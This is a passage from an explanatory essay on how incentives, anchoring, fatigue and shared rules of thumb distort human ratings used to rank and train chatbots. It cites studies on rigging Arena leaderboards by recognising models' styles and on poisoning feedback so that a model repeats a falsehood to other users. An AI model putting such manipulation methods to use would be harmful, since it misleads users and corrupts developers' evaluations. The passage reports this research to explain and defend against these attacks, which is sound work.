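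Economists have designed payments meant to reward honest answers from people with minority opinions as well. Zawojska and Krawczyk describe one such method, choice-matching, in which each person answers the question and predicts how everyone else will answer. Her bonus depends partly on the accuracy of her own prediction and partly on the average accuracy of predictions by people who gave the same answer. The method assumes that people who share an opinion make similar predictions, so someone who trusts her own prediction wants to be grouped with people who think like her.

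In the example, suppose people who prefer the blunt reply predict 70% for the cautious one, while people who prefer the cautious reply predict 85%. Suppose also that a prediction earns 10 cents times one minus its squared error, and that a rater's bonus is the average of what her own prediction and her group's prediction earn. If a rater who prefers the blunt reply is sure that 70% is right, she expects 10 cents if she states her preference honestly and about 9.89 cents if she doesn't. The difference is about a tenth of a cent, which few people would notice.

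Zawojska and Krawczyk tested choice-matching on 195 people in Warsaw. Each person first decided how much of 1,000 zloty to give to a forest-planting charity, then stated what they would pay for solar panels in public spaces. Under choice-matching, a person selected for payment might have their donation replaced by the average donation of people who had valued the panels similarly. Stated values averaged 300 zloty with this method and 198 without it, and nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth. The method relies on people who value the panels alike making similar donations, but the correlation between the two amounts was only 0.145. With choice-matching, 58% of people said they had definitely understood the instructions, compared with 81% without it.

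### Volunteers with a favorite

Visitors to a comparison site such as Arena earn nothing, so they have no financial reason to rush or copy the majority. Some may not care about the result, while others want a particular company to win. Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024), in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, calculated that if 10% of votes came from either kind of visitor, a model's rank could change by up to five places.

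Fans may still favor a model on Arena by recognizing its style, even though the site hides the models' names until after the vote. Suppose a model would win half of 10,000 honest votes, and fans who recognize it add 500 more in its favor. Its share rises to 52.4%, which adds about 17 points to its rating on the chess-style scale that such rankings use. On that scale, a lead of 400 points means winning ten times as often as losing. When several leading models are only a few points apart, 17 points can decide which ranks first.

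Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, showed that an attacker could identify with more than 95% accuracy which model wrote a reply. In an offline simulation of Arena, roughly a thousand votes were enough to change the ranking. The team worked with Arena's developers on defenses that make an attack more expensive, such as requiring a login.

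Attackers can also raise a model's rank by voting on comparisons that don't include it, because its rank depends on its rivals' scores. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) used this method to raise a model's rank with only hundreds of new votes in simulations based on past data. Both studies show that manipulation was possible, but neither shows that anyone had done it on the real site.

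Developers can also gain rank even if every vote is honest. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reports that Meta tested 27 private versions of its models on Arena before releasing Llama 4. A company that publishes only its best result benefits from luck, as in the best-of-100 example. Arena's operators disputed parts of the paper.

### Users who want a better answer next time

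Users have the strongest interest in what the chatbot does next, which gives them a reason to exaggerate. Suppose ten people score a reply from 0 to 100, and the developer adjusts the chatbot according to the average. Nine of them give evenly spread scores from 62 to 78, which average 70. The tenth thinks the reply deserves 60. Giving it 60 would make the overall average 69, but giving it 0 would lower the average to 63, which is closer to the score she thinks it deserves.

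If the developer used the median instead, her exaggeration would have no effect, because the middle of the ten scores is 69 whether she answers 60 or 0. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) build on this idea in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They prove that existing methods give raters a reason to misreport and that even one strategic rater can do great damage. Their alternative estimates each rater's preferences separately and takes a cautious version of the median. With enough raters and data, answering honestly is close to being each rater's best strategy.

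However, the same paper proves that, in the worst case, a method that fully removes the incentive to misreport does k times worse than the best possible policy, where k is the number of raters. The intuition is that a median ignores how strongly people feel, which stops exaggeration from having an effect but also gives a user whom a reply would seriously harm no more influence than one who finds it slightly annoying.

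A thumbs-down has only one strength, which limits exaggeration, but users can still click it on a useful reply to make later replies shorter. They can also coordinate their clicks, or a more skilled user can manipulate the model alone. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hilel, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025) had a model produce either a false or a harmless reply at random, then upvoted the false one. After training on this feedback, the model became more likely to repeat the falsehood to people who had not asked for it. The experiment assumes that a developer trains on clicks without filtering them well.

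Most users can more easily ignore the feedback buttons. They will get the improved model whether or not they gave feedback, so they can free-ride on other people's ratings. Those who do click may not be typical. Suppose 900 of 1,000 users are satisfied with a reply. If 1% of the satisfied users and 10% of the others click, the developer sees 9 thumbs-up and 10 thumbs-down, even though 90% of users liked the reply.

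This problem shrinks when a click changes only the replies that the same user later receives, as it might in a personalized product. She alone then gets the benefit of her feedback or the harm from a misleading click.

### Yes-saying

Some people say yes to a survey question regardless of its content, out of politeness or to end the interview sooner. Mohr and colleagues suggest that respondents may do this when they don't expect to pay. Raters can do the same with a thumbs-up button, though not with a pairwise comparison, since they lose nothing by approving a reply.

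Suppose 85% of raters are attentive, and that 80% of them would approve a good reply and 30% would approve a bad one. If the other 15% of raters approve everything, the overall approval rate is 83% for the good reply and 40.5% for the bad one. The good reply still has the higher rate, but the gap shrinks from 50 percentage points to 42.5.

As with pooled scores, the ranking can change if yes-saying is more common for some kinds of reply, such as friendly chats, than for others, such as answers to tax questions.

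Developers can estimate the problem by occasionally showing paid raters a reply that belongs to a different prompt. If 15% approve it, developers can recover the attentive raters' approval rate by subtracting 15 points from the overall rate and dividing by 0.85, so 40.5% becomes 30% again. They need separate estimates for chats and tax questions if raters are more generous with one than the other. The method is also hard to use on a live product, because customers who wanted an answer would get the wrong reply.

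## Many repeated judgments

People in the Alaska survey voted on the escort ships and then answered one follow-up question at a second price, while each labeller in Whitfill and Slocum's study made roughly 5,000 comparisons. If people discover what they want by answering, raters should have firmer preferences than survey respondents.

### Whether practice reveals preferences

The economist Charles Plott called this idea the discovered preference hypothesis in 1996. As Sugden (2024) explains in *Daniel Kahneman and the concept of the true self*, Plott assumed that everyone has coherent preferences, even if their first decisions don't show them. In his view, many biases can affect people in an unfamiliar task, but with enough incentive and experience they arrive at "considered choices". The hypothesis therefore requires both repetition and a reason to care about the result.

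Kahneman replied that Plott used psychology only to explain mistakes, as if accurate judgment needed no explanation. In his example, people overestimate distances in fog because they treat blur as a sign of distance, but the same cue helps them judge distances correctly in clear air. A rater's preference for length may work similarly. It misleads her about a padded letter but helps her judge others, because longer letters often are more thorough, so practice gives her little reason to drop it.

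The survey evidence most favorable to Plott comes from Bateman, Burgess and colleagues (2008), in *Learning design contingent valuation (LDCV)*. They tested three accounts of what people bring to a survey:

- People already know their values, so a single yes/no question is enough, as the NOAA panel's guidelines imply.
- People discover their values through repetition and experience.
- People give answers that fit together but depend on an arbitrary starting number.

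Bateman and colleagues used the same two-price format as the Alaska survey. This format is known for anchoring, the starting-point bias seen in the seabird experiment. Someone who values a program at $65 may accept a price of $30 and then refuse $60, because the $30 has lowered her idea of what the program is worth. When people repeated the task, their answers moved toward what standard theory predicts, and the usual bias and anchoring disappeared. Bateman and colleagues rejected the first and third accounts in favor of learning.

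However, answers can also settle because people have picked up a number from the survey itself. *Testing preference formation in learning design contingent valuation (LDCV)* (Aravena, Hutchinson and colleagues), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, therefore distinguishes values that people discover from consistent values shaped by the preceding price.

### Consistent answers from an arbitrary start

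Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003), in *Coherent Arbitrariness*, showed that people can value products consistently without having discovered what the products are worth to them. They asked 55 business students whether they would buy each of six products at a price equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then asked for the most they would pay. The students knew they might have to buy one of the products. Those with numbers in the top fifth offered an average of $56 for a cordless keyboard, compared with $16 for those in the bottom fifth. Yet more than 95% of the students valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball.

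Practice did not remove the effect. In another experiment, 132 people listened to 30 seconds of a piercing noise. Some were then asked whether they would hear it again for 10 cents, some whether they would for 50 cents, and the rest were not asked either question. Over nine trials with real noise and real payments, everyone stated the least they would accept to hear the noise for 10, 30 or 60 seconds. People who had been asked about 50 cents wanted about 60 cents on average, and those who had been asked about 10 cents wanted about 40. Both groups wanted more money for longer noises, and the gap between them did not close significantly over the nine trials.

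The researchers also auctioned the noises in groups of six to eight people, after a starting question that mentioned either 10 cents or $1. The experimenter wrote every bid on a board. Bids tended to draw closer together within each group, but for a minute of noise they still averaged $2.11 in the groups asked about $1 and 67 cents in the groups asked about 10 cents. The price each group moved toward therefore depended on a number the experimenter had picked.

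These gaps may be larger than usual. When Maniadis, Tufano and List repeated the noise experiment for a 2014 paper, the starting price had a much weaker effect.

Raters don't name prices, and some of the results suggest that they avoid the problem. The starting price did not affect how people ranked the noise against other annoyances, such as missing a bus or buying spoiled milk. It also made no significant difference to whether they would rather hear the noise or have a finger squeezed in a vise. Raters make the same kind of relative judgment in a pairwise comparison.

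The paper's last experiment is less reassuring. In it, 59 people chose between listening to the noise and drinking a mixture of Gatorade and vinegar. Half first considered one minute of noise as the alternative to a medium-sized drink, and the other half considered three minutes. Later, the first half would put up with an average of 82 seconds of noise to avoid a drink, and the other half 162 seconds. An arbitrary starting point can evidently change how people trade one unpleasant thing for another, even when no money is involved.

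Raters make a similar trade-off when they decide how much extra reading a useful fact is worth. Suppose each additional fact takes 20 more words in one rater's first batch of replies and 200 more in another's. If both usually choose the more informative reply, the second rater may come to see 200 words as a reasonable length for a fact. Her later choices could then be fully consistent with each other and still differ from the first rater's. A developer could test for this effect by assigning new raters' first batches at random and giving everyone the same pairs a week later.

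### Convergence on observed prices

People may also adjust their values to match the prices they see in a market. Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2003), in *Do Anomalies Disappear in Repeated Markets?*, called this shaping and designed an experiment to distinguish it from learning. They found that repetition could move people's values toward the prices they observed.

Shaping can make an anomaly shrink even when nobody has learned anything. Suppose five people bid $1, $2, $3, $4 and $5 for a mug in an auction where the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid. Everyone sees a price of $4, which is above the average bid of $3. Five owners then ask $4, $5, $6, $7 and $8 for their mugs, and the one who asks least receives the second-lowest asking price, $5, which is below the average of $6. If everybody moves halfway toward the price they saw, the average bid rises to $3.50 and the average asking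 price falls to $5.50. The gap between WTA and WTP shrinks from $3 to $2 only because of how the auctions set their prices.

Other anomalies are harder to remove through repetition. In a preference reversal, someone chooses a likely small prize over a long shot at a large one but puts a higher price on the long shot. Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2009), in *Preference reversals and disparities between willingness to pay and willingness to accept*, again found that repeated trading narrowed the gap between buying and selling prices, but preference reversals did not fade. Braga, Humphrey and Starmer (2009), in *Market experience eliminates some anomalies—and creates new ones*, found that a moderate amount of trading removed the usual reversal and that further trading produced the opposite one. This is hard to reconcile with Plott's hypothesis, because people who had discovered their preferences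 should have kept acting on them.

Markets might still help people learn through market discipline, which Isoni, Brooks and colleagues (2016) contrast with shaping. Discipline encourages people to correct behavior that doesn't serve their preferences. For instance, someone who overpays for a mug may bid less next time. Raters get little such discipline, since an annotator loses nothing when a letter she preferred fails to get the boiler repaired. She may, however, see which letter her colleagues chose, and that can influence her much as a price influences a bidder. Beraldo, Filoso and Stimolo (2014), who studied shaping and conformity in auctions, also concluded that market interaction plays a decisive role in defining preferences.

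### Order and fatigue

A choice experiment is closer to a rating session than an auction is, because respondents work through a series of cards. *A comparison of responses to single and repeated discrete choice questions* reports that respondents' first choices in such a series did not differ significantly from the choices of people who answered only one question, but that the costs respondents had already seen influenced their later choices.

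A respondent who has seen a project offered for $20 may refuse a similar one at $60 for several reasons. She may hope to get the lower price, or the $60 may feel like a bad deal by comparison. She may also treat the costs on the cards as clues to what such projects are worth. Using only each respondent's first answer might not solve the problem, because people also get better at using the cards with practice.

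In 2012, Brett Day and colleagues found order effects in a large survey about tap water. Showing respondents the choices in advance changed the pattern of the effects but did not remove them.

When people rate AI outputs, earlier replies can set the standard for later ones. A mediocre reply may score 80 after ten poor replies but lower after ten good ones. In 2017, Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn found such effects in three crowdsourced datasets, where the previous item sometimes raised and sometimes lowered the next score. These shifts should mostly cancel when raters compare two replies side by side, and showing each rater the prompts in a different random order would turn much of the remaining shift into random error.

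Fatigue is more dangerous if it changes which features raters use. Suppose again that the short letter to the landlord deserves a score 0.5 higher than the long one. A fresh rater adds 0.2 to the long letter's score for its length, and a tired rater, who skims, adds 0.8. By the Bradley-Terry formula, 57% of fresh raters and 43% of tired raters choose the short letter. If half of the labels come from tired raters, the vote is tied and the reward model learns to score the letters equally.

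A developer can check for this by estimating the effect of length separately for the first and last hour of a shift. Agreement between raters would be a poor warning sign, because in this example it is 51% in both hours.

### What raters learn from feedback

Practice improves judgment most reliably when people find out whether they were right. Kahneman and the psychologist Gary Klein concluded in 2009 that an expert's intuition deserves trust only if her field is regular enough to learn and she has had enough opportunity to learn it. A weather forecaster knows by the next evening whether it rained, but an annotator who rates a letter drafted for a tenant rarely hears what happened after the tenant sent it. She is more likely to hear that her rating broke a guideline or that two colleagues disagreed with it. Users may find out how well a response worked, but often only after they have rated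 it.

A simple model shows what raters can learn from such feedback. Write a rater's impression of how much better one output is than another as

d + s + p

where d is the actual difference for the user, s is an error that the guideline or the team shares, and p is the rater's own random error. Her colleagues' choices are based on d + s, plus random errors of their own. By trying to match them, she can learn to reduce p, but she has no way to tell s from d.

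Practice should therefore make raters more consistent, but more accurate only where their shared standard already favors the better output. The table reuses the boiler letters. In the middle columns, raters share no error, so the better letter leads by the full 0.5. In the last two, all raters give the worse letter a bonus of 0.8 for being longer, which puts the better letter 0.3 behind. Agreement is the chance that two raters choose the same letter.

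| Rater's random error | No shared error: choose the better letter | Agreement | Shared bonus for length: choose the better letter | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 62% | 53% | 43% | 51% |
| Cut to half | 73% | 61% | 35% | 54% |
| Cut to a quarter | 88% | 79% | 23% | 64% |

Agreement among raters rises with practice in both cases, so a developer who tracks only agreement can't tell the cases apart. When raters all favor longer letters, practice nearly halves the proportion who choose the better letter.

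The fairest test of this prediction would follow annotators over several months and compare their choices with what later happened to users. Such data seem rare. The closest experiment used a game in which the researchers knew the correct answer.

### Raters trained to follow a formula

Developers usually choose a formula to describe how people make comparisons. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026) instead tried training people to make comparisons that fit the formula.

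Their participants compared short clips of a vehicle in a grid world, where each move subtracted 1 point, a coin added 1 and reaching the goal added 50. Suppose the vehicle starts ten moves from the goal. In one clip, it makes three moves away from the goal and collects two coins, for a total of −1. In the other, it makes three moves toward the goal, for a total of −3. The standard model assumes that people judge by total reward, so it predicts that they will prefer the clip with the coins. If they instead judge by regret, Knox and colleagues' measure of departure from the best possible decisions, they will prefer the other clip, because the vehicle can then finish with up to 40 points overall, compared with 36 after the first clip.

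The researchers taught everyone the scoring rules. They then trained one group to judge by total reward and another by regret, and gave a control group no formula. Each group had ten people, and each person compared 50 pairs of clips. Both trained groups followed their formula significantly more closely than the control group did.

The team then learned a reward function from each group's choices and counted how often it produced near-optimal driving. Compared with the control group, it did so more often when people were trained to judge by regret, but less often when they were trained to judge by total reward. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues write in their conclusion that all the training led to better reward functions, which contradicts the total-reward result.

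They attribute the poor result to non-identifiability, which means that different reward functions can fit the same choices. This can happen, for example, because both clips in a pair have the same length. If every move earned 1 point instead of costing 1, the totals of two three-move clips would both rise by 6, and the choice between them would stay the same. But a vehicle that earns a point for every move does best by driving around forever. Even if raters followed the formula perfectly, their choices would not prevent this mistake unless some of the clips reached the goal.

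In a further experiment, people learned a formula in the delivery game and then judged clips from a different game with a spaceship. Those trained on total reward kept following it. Those trained on regret followed it no more closely than the control group, and they reported more trouble concentrating. Yet both trained groups' choices led to better reward functions than the control group's. So the result could improve without a measurable rise in conformity, and could get worse even when conformity rose.

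The team also tried changing only the question, with nine people in each group. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved people slightly toward judging by total reward. Asking which path showed better decision-making had no significant effect. In a version of the game with random tunnels, a question that the researchers wrote to encourage a different formula significantly moved people toward judging by regret. Developers who reword a guideline may likewise teach raters an unintended rule.

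These groups were very small, and the participants trained for one session instead of working for months. The formulas also differ mainly when people judge a series of actions, so the results apply more directly to an AI agent that carries out a long task than to a single reply. But the experiment shows that raters' fit to a formula can be a poor guide to the quality of the resulting reward function. The researchers could see this only because they knew the true scoring rules, and developers who train chatbots have no such rules.

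### Ten raters with one rule of thumb

Suppose ten annotators compare 100 pairs of replies to legal questions. During training, they all pick up the rule of thumb that the reply citing a law is better. This rule selects the more useful reply in 70 of the pairs, but in the other 30 the cited law is irrelevant or out of date.

Another ten annotators follow no common rule. Each also picks the more useful reply 70% of the time, but they make their mistakes independently.

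| | Ten raters with one rule | Ten raters with independent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of each rater | 70% | 70% |
| Agreement between two raters | 100% | 58% |
| Accuracy of the majority, with ties broken at random | 70% | 90% |

An employer who judges teams by agreement would keep the first team and retrain the second, although the second team's majority makes a third as many mistakes. The employer would also lose a useful warning, because about nine in ten of the second team's wrong verdicts come from a tie or a 6–4 vote, and reviewing the close votes would find most of them. The same review would find none of the first team's 30 mistakes, since that team is unanimous on all of them.

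Test questions with known answers may not help either, if the person who wrote them uses the same rule. Showing the annotators the same pairs a month later would not help, because they would repeat their choices. Adding an irrelevant citation to one of two identical replies would expose the rule, but the developer would first have to suspect that citations were the problem. Without that suspicion, the developer could send a sample of the unanimous pairs to lawyers who had not seen the guidelines, or ask the users a few weeks later what happened when they relied on the advice.
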